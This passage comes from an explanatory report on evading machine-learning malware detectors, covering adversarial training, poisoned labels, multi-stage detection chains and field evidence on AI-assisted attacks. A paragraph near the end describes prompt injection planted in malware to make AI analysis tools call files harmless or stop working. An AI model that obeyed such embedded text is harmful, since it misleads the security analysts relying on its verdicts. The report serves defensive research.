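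A change that almost never occurs naturally hardly affects the average, but an attacker may choose exactly that change. The experiments at McAfee and by Lucas and colleagues showed that random changes achieve much less than chosen ones, in attacks and in training. Natural variation isn't purely random, but it isn't aimed at the model's weak points, so a detector trained on traces from thousands of computers could still fail against an attacker who searches for those points.

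Adversarial training can miss ordinary variation because it covers only the changes on the developer's list. AutoRobust's list, for example, didn't include removing actions, although actions also disappear from traces by chance. If the original traces all come from one sandbox, the altered versions will share most of its peculiarities. The hardened Android detectors in McFadden and colleagues' study were difficult to evade but remained poor at recognising apps from later years.

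Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier with one real feature and one spurious feature. Training on small changes usually reduces the model's reliance on the spurious feature if that feature predicts the label fairly well but not overwhelmingly, but can increase it if the spurious feature is the easier of the two to classify by. This theoretical result concerns small numerical changes, so it may not apply to AutoRobust's kind of training. Still, it is a reason to worry about hardening a model on data from a single sandbox, where an installed browser can be a perfect sign of malware.

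A developer could combine the methods by collecting traces of each program from several computers and then searching for altered versions of each trace. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on endpoint data.

### More data can bring more wrong labels

A security company that receives millions of new files a day has to label most of them automatically. If the labelling system misses altered malware, the file enters the training data as a benign example. Attackers can cause this deliberately, which is called data poisoning, but it can also happen as a side effect of ordinary evasion.

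In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) tested how much wrong labels in training data harm static detectors. They used five tools to alter Windows malware and produced 44,347 files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware or trojan. They then added some of the altered files to a detector's training data with varying shares of wrong labels, and measured how many other altered files the resulting detector classified as benign.

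On the family dataset, this evasion rate was 26.1% before any altered files were added to the training data. It rose to 92.8% when altered files labelled benign made up 0.5% of that data. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 both before and after, so testing on those files alone would not have revealed the problem.

So few files probably have such a large effect because the tools leave similar marks on everything they alter. A handful of wrong labels can teach the model that those marks indicate benign software. With correct labels, the same files have the opposite effect and serve as adversarial training. In the family dataset, the altered files generally reduced evasion when no more than 10% of them had wrong labels, and increased it when 20% or more did. The type dataset started with a much higher evasion rate, 72.9%, and evasion still fell with up to 20% wrong labels, and in some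 cases with 30%.

These thresholds may not apply to behavioural detectors, because all the features were static. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check that the altered files still worked, and the training and test files came from the same tools. Natural labelling errors, like those for Roblox, are probably more scattered and so less harmful than errors that all involve the same marks.

The study also supports training on varied data. The detector trained on the family dataset caught 99.2% of ordinary malware from that dataset but only 27.5% from the type dataset. The detector trained on the type dataset caught 97.5% from its own dataset and 87.7% from the family dataset. Košťál and Jureček think the family dataset contains too many similar programs from too few families, 17 in all, which would explain why the detector trained on it did so well on that dataset and so poorly on the other. As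 with the sandbox traces, a large collection can lack variety.

### Artificial traces and more realistic sandboxes

Researchers without access to customers' computers can try to create variety artificially. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) cites a detector whose developers expanded their API call sequences with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Beyond Detection* (2025) uses a language model for web shells, which are scripts that let an intruder control a web server. Given a description of a family's behaviour and a few real traces, the model generates ten new traces with minor variations.

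This kind of data augmentation can add examples to a small malware family, but it is unlikely to close the gap between sandboxes and endpoints. A generator that has seen only sandbox traces has no information about what the same program does on a customer's computer. The generated traces may also describe behaviour that no program could produce, as happens with gradient-based adversarial examples. Recording the same program in a second sandbox at least ensures that every difference between the two traces comes from a real run.

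Another option is to make sandboxes more like real computers. Kaya and colleagues consider this possible in principle but an open problem, since a sandbox would have to imitate both the variety of software people have and how they use it. What counts as realistic also changes over time. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) examines whether the AI software now found on many computers gives malware a new way to recognise a sandbox, and whether operators can prevent this by installing or faking such software.

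New research still relies on sandbox data. For example, *What Malware Actually Does*, from November 2026, trains and tests its classifier on sandbox runs. One reason is that few researchers can get data from real computers. Kaya and colleagues aren't allowed to share their endpoint traces, so they offer to run other teams' detectors on them and publish the scores. The leaderboard on their project page lists six models, all their own, entered in March 2025.

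## Tests of whole detection systems

Most of the experiments so far tested one model by itself, but an antivirus product combines several kinds of detector. Malware that evades the behavioural model may still match a signature, so a high attack success rate against one model doesn't mean the attack would get past the product. Combining detectors also creates a weakness, because a mistake at an early stage can keep later stages from examining a program.

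### How products combine detectors

Kaya and colleagues describe the usual order of detection stages on endpoints. The product first checks lists of known malware and signatures, which rarely raise false alarms. A static model then scores the file. Behavioural analysis comes last, so it receives the harder programs that the earlier stages couldn't classify. Each stage takes longer than the one before, from hundredths of a second for signatures to several seconds for running a program.

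Real products can combine several models and methods of analysis. According to Microsoft, small models in Defender Antivirus give a verdict on the customer's computer within milliseconds, and the product sends unfamiliar files or descriptions of them to larger models in the cloud. Defender analyses behaviour in several places, including an emulator, a cloud sandbox and a monitor that checks programs after they start. The monitor allows Defender to stop a program that it has already let run.

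Suppose altered malware has a probability *a* of passing the signatures, *b* of then passing the static model, and *c* of then passing the behavioural model. If it has to pass all three, then

P(evasion) = *a* · *b* · *c*

If malware evades three detectors in sequence with probabilities *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, then 15% of it gets through all three. The second and third probabilities apply only to malware that has evaded the earlier detectors. Testing each detector separately doesn't measure them, because malware that evades one detector may be more likely than other malware to evade the next.

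Many systems save time by running the behavioural model only on programs that the static model has not cleared as harmless. If the static model clears two thirds of the malware it fails to flag, and only the remaining third reaches the behavioural model, evasion in this example rises from 15% to 25%, even though the individual models are no worse than before.

### A misdirected file in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe a weakness that Gmail had in scanning attachments. After a signature check, a model called Magika helps to identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, Gmail may never send it to the scanner that would have recognised it.

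Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so an attacker could study it in full. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time when it was tested on its own. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got malware past Gmail's whole detection system, including its other file-type checks, but only as a proof of concept.

Adversarial training on changes of up to 10 bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time. The researchers instead gave Gmail a private version of the model, which Google has deployed. It partly scrambles its input with a secret key, so attacks designed on the public version transfer poorly. Even with a great deal of computing power, an attacker then had to change 50 bytes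 to succeed 20% of the time. Magika reads files rather than behaviour, but a behavioural model at the end of a chain depends on the earlier stages in the same way.

### A research system with three stages

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a full chain. Vendors keep their designs secret, so the researchers built their own system, OBELISK, from public components.

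The first stage has 236 malware signatures and a list of 2,648 known Windows system files. The researchers discarded every signature that matched a benign program in the training data. They did this because of their experience with an earlier system, described in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), in which roughly 2,700 public signatures wrongly flagged about 0.9% of benign programs. Signatures have no threshold to adjust, so no setting of the model in the later stage could bring that system's false-positive rate below this level.

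OBELISK's second stage is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees that use static features. The third is Nebula, the transformer built by Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, which here processes emulator reports.

The training data contained 71,505 malicious and 28,707 benign programs, and the test data contained 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign programs. The malware came from a security vendor's collection and belonged to seven types, including ransomware and keyloggers. The training malware dated from January 2022 and the test malware from April. About half of the benign test programs came from a software collection gathered in 2024. The emulator produced usable reports for 78,084 of the 100,212 training programs, of which 67,611 were unique.

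In the standard version of OBELISK, every program that the first two stages don't flag goes to the behavioural stage, unless it is on the list of known system files. The other versions use two thresholds. If *p* is the static model's estimate that a program is malware, then

- *p* ≤ δ means that the system labels the program benign
- *p* ≥ 1 − δ means that the system labels it malicious
- any value in between sends it to the behavioural stage

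A larger δ saves time because fewer programs need emulation. The same rule can also reduce the training data if each stage is trained only on programs that the earlier stages left undecided. The researchers compared four versions.

| Version | Can the static model clear programs? | Programs used to train the static model | Reports used to train the behavioural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
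| Filtered in use only | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Static training also filtered | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| Fully filtered | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

The tests used 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of the three filtered versions. Including the standard version, there were 37 configurations, each set to a false-positive rate of about 1%.

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

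The researchers defined four attackers by what each knew about the whole system. The first knew nothing about its internals and used a public static model as a surrogate. The second also knew the signatures, which is realistic because many products store them on customers' computers. The third had OBELISK's static model but not its signatures, and the fourth had both. None knew the thresholds or had the behavioural model.

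All four altered the same 700 malware samples, 100 of each type, by adding inert content to the program files. Each attacker had several variants of every sample, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any variant evaded the system. This criterion measures the worst case for the defender within the limits of these attacks.

The share of attacks that fooled both the model they were designed on and the complete system rose with the attacker's knowledge, from the first attacker to the fourth.

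Much of the difference came from the signatures. In the standard system, they stopped about 75% of attacks by the two attackers who didn't know them, but only about 25% by the two who did. Whether an attacker had the static model made no difference at this stage. Attackers who knew the signatures could avoid adding content that matched them, so many of the matches behind the 75% figure must have been to marks left by the alteration, not to the malware itself. The much larger set of signatures in the 2025 system matched only 34% of the unaltered malware from the same test collection.

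The group had seen a similar effect in *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024), which tested another chain of signatures, static models and Nebula on malware altered to evade one of the static models. The full chain caught 86% of this malware, compared with 76% without the behavioural stage and 71% without the signatures. Some of the added content had triggered signatures that the original malware didn't. These matches help against careless attackers, but a defender can't count on them once the attacker knows the signatures or uses a different kind of change.

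### How filtering weakened the system

The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, though other versions matched it against the attacker who had only the static model. The fully filtered versions were the least robust. The standard version never lets altered malware skip the behavioural check because of a low static score, whereas in a version with δ set to 0.037, an attacker who gets the static score below that value evades the whole system.

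The filtered versions did best at intermediate values of δ. On average, the most robust fully filtered configuration had a detection rate for altered malware less than 10% below that of the standard system. Moderate filtering may therefore be a reasonable compromise, but the most aggressive filtering made evasion easier.

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 study, in which a system whose static model was trained on filtered data was more robust than a static model trained on all the data. But only the system used signatures, so the comparison couldn't separate their effect from that of the training data. Every OBELISK configuration uses signatures, and training on less data didn't make the system more robust.

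The behavioural stage helped stop attacks only when it had trained on the full dataset. The model trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost nothing that had passed the first two stages. It had few examples to learn from, and all of them were programs that were hard for the static model to classify, so it may not have learned what typical malware does. The experiment doesn't show which of these two problems mattered more. This configuration also had the largest δ, so much of the altered malware probably never reached the behavioural stage.

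### Malware whose behaviour didn't change

The attacks on OBELISK targeted the static stage, alone or together with the signatures. None tried to change what the malware did when it ran. The study therefore shows how well a behavioural model catches malware that has got past the other stages, but not how well it detects malware whose behaviour has been altered. *Tarallo* and AutoRobust tested that on single models.

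Ponte and colleagues left out attacks that change the malware's behaviour because they found no stable public tools for carrying them out. Some published methods have no public code, others depend on a sandbox discontinued in 2021, and others only edit features. Researchers who test static detectors do have well-maintained open software, which is probably part of the reason so much of the evidence on evasion concerns static models. Ponte and colleagues expect their robustness figures to be optimistic because attackers could also change the malware's behaviour.

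They also argue that attackers would do best to concentrate on the static stage, since the behavioural stage rarely stops attacks that get past the static one. This is convincing for the heavily filtered versions, but less so for the standard version, where the behavioural stage did stop some attacks and an attacker would gain more by evading it.

The researchers didn't let attackers adjust their malware to the full system's verdicts either. If every query reached the emulator and the queries ran one after another, 500 queries at 8.1 seconds each would take about 68 minutes for one sample, and about 33 days for 700 samples in each configuration. The attackers prepared their samples on the early stages and then tried them on the whole system. An attacker with time to query the whole system should do at least as well.

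Another reason for caution is that the test left out programs that crashed the emulator, although a real product has to label them. In the SLIFER experiments, Nebula's emulator failed on 39% of the programs in one collection and 45% in another. Labelling the failures malicious raised the whole system's false-positive rate on the second collection from 6.4% to 26%. Labelling them benign avoided these false alarms but lowered detection of altered malware from 93% to 86%. Ponte and colleagues recommended the benign label, so malware can benefit from being hard to emulate.

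Suitable data is also scarce. Kaya and colleagues couldn't test a full chain because they had behavioural traces from endpoints but could find the program files for less than 10% of the samples. Saul and colleagues point to a public collection of nearly 50,000 malware behaviour reports that contains no reports for benign programs. Benchmarks such as *EXE-Bench* (2026) still rank individual models.

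### The price of a more robust system

Emulation takes up most of the computing time. OBELISK took about 0.26 seconds per program to extract static features and 8.1 seconds for emulation. Every version that used all the behavioural reports took at least 100 hours to train, mostly because of data preparation. Emulating only the 3,373 programs in the smallest training set would take less than eight hours.

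In use, the standard system needed at least four seconds per program on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Malware usually triggered an early alarm, but most benign programs went through all three stages. A service that checks a million programs a day would need to run about 46 machines like the researchers' constantly. Attacks made the systems even slower, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator.

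Ponte and colleagues give different advice for different needs.

| Defender's situation | Recommended version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No single priority | Fully filtered, intermediate δ | Not the best on any measure |
| Little computing power for training or use | Fully filtered, largest δ | Attackers can get through by evading the static model alone |
| Ample computing power for training but not for use | Filtered in use only, intermediate δ | Long training |
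| Detection and robustness matter most | Standard | Several seconds per program |

The version recommended for defenders with little computing power caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Those figures do not show that it was also one of the easiest to evade. The version recommended for defenders with no single priority also comes from the least robust family, so an organisation that expects targeted attacks may prefer one of the last two options.

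### Tests of commercial products

Later stages seem to contribute more to protection in commercial products than in OBELISK. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organisation, tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent malware samples in its *Malware Protection Test* (2026). With an internet connection, the products detected an average of 96.8% of the samples before the samples ran. When the testers ran the rest, the average protection rate rose to 99.79%, so the products stopped more than nine tenths of the malware that their scans had missed. Behavioural detection was only one of the methods available at that point, and nobody had altered the samples to fool a particular model. Each product raised between two and 54 false alarms.

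AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection* (2025) reports a test of six business products against 15 targeted attacks each. The products blocked 80 of the 90 attacks. They stopped 46 before the malware ran, 30 as it started and four after recognising its actions. Three products blocked all 15 attacks, while the weakest blocked nine. The vendors chose to take part and could adjust their products' settings, so the results may not be typical.

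Neither test compared original malware with altered versions. AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (2026) did so for tools used in advanced persistent threats, which are long-running attacks on chosen targets. Slight modifications that left the malicious behaviour unchanged lowered detection by some consumer products. Every product detected more than 99% of the original samples when the testers ran them, according to AAP's *AV-Comparatives Publishes APT Detection Coverage 2026 for Consumers* (2026). As in the OBELISK study, the modifications did not test how the products handle altered behaviour.

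## What has been seen in real attacks

There appears to be no well-documented case of criminals adding activity to malware specifically to mislead a behavioural model. Attackers may not need to, since simpler methods often work, but successful evasion also tends to go unrecorded. There is better evidence that attackers repeatedly test malware against security products, and AI is making this easier.

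### Why successful evasion is hard to see

A security company mostly learns about malware when its products detect it. If 100 malicious programs reach its customers and its products detect 80, the company's alert records contain only those 80. A detection rate calculated from those records alone would be 100%, whatever the true rate was.

Missed malware is sometimes discovered later, when another product flags it or a victim calls in investigators. Kaya and colleagues' endpoint traces, for example, included malware that had got past the earlier stages of an antivirus product. But a miss alone doesn't show what the attacker intended. A program might open a hundred ordinary documents to look harmless or to find something to steal.

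Most field reports also come from companies that sell protection, which have reasons to describe a threat as serious and to say their own products can stop it. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an interview with Andy Piazza, who directs its threat intelligence. He said market demand for "AI impact" was driving a hype cycle.

On 25 August 2026, Unit 42 reported that existing defences cope with AI-assisted malware. But two days later, it warned that AI had given attackers the advantage and that organisations were unprepared for what was coming (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Both statements could be true, since the first was about malware files and the second was about AI agents, which can carry out many steps of an attack themselves.

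### Twelve samples out of 405

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) searched records from customers' computers for 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found 12, or 3%. Palo Alto's endpoint product raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Unit 42 concludes that existing behavioural detection works on this malware because AI changes how people write the code, not how the code runs.

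The samples came from Palo Alto's sandbox service, VirusTotal and published research. The researchers included anything with a connection to AI, even cryptocurrency miners that only had "ChatGPT" in the filename. The samples not found on customers' computers fell into three groups: demonstrations of a technique, files that organisations used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. Many of the demonstrations could not have harmed anyone as written, because they targeted only the computer they ran on or private network addresses.

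The 3% figure therefore depends heavily on what people upload to public collections. If the researchers had found another 405 demonstrations, it would have halved without any change in real attacks. Each file also counts only once, however widely it spreads. One of the 12, a fake recipe app, appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

The search could also have missed malware that did reach customers. The researchers identified samples by their SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes completely when a single byte of the file changes, so a rebuilt copy of the same malware would not have matched. Some attackers rebuild often. Most of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, whose developer compiled several within six days. (Unit 42's text gives seven versions, but its list of samples has eight, which is the number needed to make 12.)

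Unit 42 also claims that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections, sandboxes and test platforms, but its records cover only its own customers. The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they ended 14 months before publication and predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

Detecting all 12 samples is a good result, but the test was small. A product that missed 22% of such malware would still catch 12 samples in a row about 5% of the time, and these 12 were far from independent, since most were versions of the same program. The collection also included only samples that someone had already recognised as malware, so the test could not measure how often the product misses AI-assisted malware that nobody has identified.

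There is even less evidence on behavioural detection. Unit 42 describes only one detection in detail, that of the recipe app. The app had a genuine code-signing certificate, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioural analytics then flagged it as suspicious because its signer was rare among the organisation's computers and its contents looked packed or encrypted. Neither signal concerns what the program did when it ran. The final verdict came from a sandbox, which is closer to the kind of detection evasion researchers study.

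Arctic Wolf, another security company, analysed AI-assisted malware samples and found that signature-based antivirus detected nothing in 39% of them. This doesn't contradict Unit 42's more reassuring finding, because newly written code shares few byte sequences with known malware but may still behave like it. Neither company tested whether attackers had altered that behaviour to fool a model, so their figures don't show how well products handle adversarial examples.

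### A commercial model that researchers got past

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make the antivirus model of another company, Cylance, label most known malware benign. They had studied the product first, and they changed only the contents of the files, without changing how the malware worked. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019, VU#489481), gives the reported success rate as about 85%. Cylance measured a rate of 50% in its own tests.

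According to SecurityWeek, the researchers tested 384 malicious files. Cylance replied that they had bypassed one component in certain circumstances, not the whole product.

The model used static features, so the case gives no direct evidence about behavioural detectors. But the CERT Coordination Center blamed the model's over-reliance on specific details, which it considered a common weakness of machine learning. Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The centre thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and expected no easy solution. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

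The warning describes a demonstration by researchers and does not mention criminals using the method. The demonstration shows that outsiders can learn enough about a commercial model to evade it, as Klein and Peters had warned four years earlier.

### Do attackers need adversarial machine learning?

Attackers may have little reason to use adversarial examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Their main reason is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so they are unlikely to use a sophisticated attack while a crude one still succeeds.

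Researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then examined a security company's detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

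As is usual with field data, the most successful evasions are the most likely to be missing from this evidence. People can report only the incidents they notice, and a page that the detector confidently labelled harmless would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that monitor network traffic, and adds that real attackers lack access to the model's gradients and usually can't query the model.

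Real systems can also be harder to probe than laboratory ones. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, whose first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. Its verdicts depend on several layers and don't appear immediately, so an attacker gets little useful feedback. This protection is weaker for antivirus software, because attackers can install it on their own computers.

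However, Rosenberg and colleagues' attacks without a surrogate showed that an attacker doesn't need gradients to evade a model. Nasr and colleagues respond to the same objection in their study of Gmail. They suggest that an attacker could search by trial and error, which they model by replacing the gradients in their own attack with random choices. Gradients mainly help an attacker find the most promising changes to try, so an attacker without them would probably need more attempts.

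The main issue is then how much money and effort those attempts take, which researchers rarely measure well. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Most counted queries, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

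### How AI lowers the cost of repeated attempts

If probing is limited mainly by the human time it takes, an AI agent that can alter a program, test it and try again greatly reduces that limit. On the economic argument, we would then expect more probing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also forecast that by 2027 skilled attackers would "highly likely" use AI automation to help with evasion.

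The best-known published test comes from Kyle Avery, a researcher at Outflank, a company that simulates attacks for its clients. He trained an open language model, Qwen 2.5, to produce malware that gets past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. According to ITC.ua, the model succeeded about 8% of the time, roughly ten times as often as other models. Windows Central reports that the work took about three months and that training cost $1,500 to $1,600. Three months of an expert's time would normally cost far more than the training, but an attacker would have to do this work only once.

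An 8% success rate is low for a single program but more worrying if an attacker can make many. But programs from the same model probably resemble each other, so a product that catches one may well catch the next. Each failure on a real target could also alert the defender. The 8% applies to the whole product, so it doesn't show how often the behavioural part failed. The figure dates from 2025, and newer models might do considerably better.

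According to Aviatrix, in June 2026 the security company Sophos identified an attacker who used AI to write malware and test it against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The attacker's system then revised the malware based on the results. This is the closest of these cases to the repeated probing in laboratory studies, but the account gives no success rate and doesn't establish that the attacker was targeting learned models rather than signatures or rules.

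Some attackers have also begun to target the AI tools that help analysts read suspicious files. They plant text in malware to make the AI judge the file harmless or refuse to continue. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco Talos found 84 such samples from four malware families, and that the best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes a case that the security company ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The planted text had no effect on what the program did, so this tactic is different from evading a behavioural detector.

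### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with AI agent software designed for testing defences. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agency thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

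The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which Unit 42 published on the same day, gives a similar account of campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system using standard tools and left distinct traces. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost. As long as many organisations leave basic weaknesses open, an attacker gains more by searching for them quickly than by hiding from a behavioural model.

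That could change as organisations fix those weaknesses or as the software improves. The NCSC warned that future versions might be harder to detect if their developers prioritise stealth. Noisy attacks are the easiest to notice and report, so quieter ones may already be more common than these accounts suggest.
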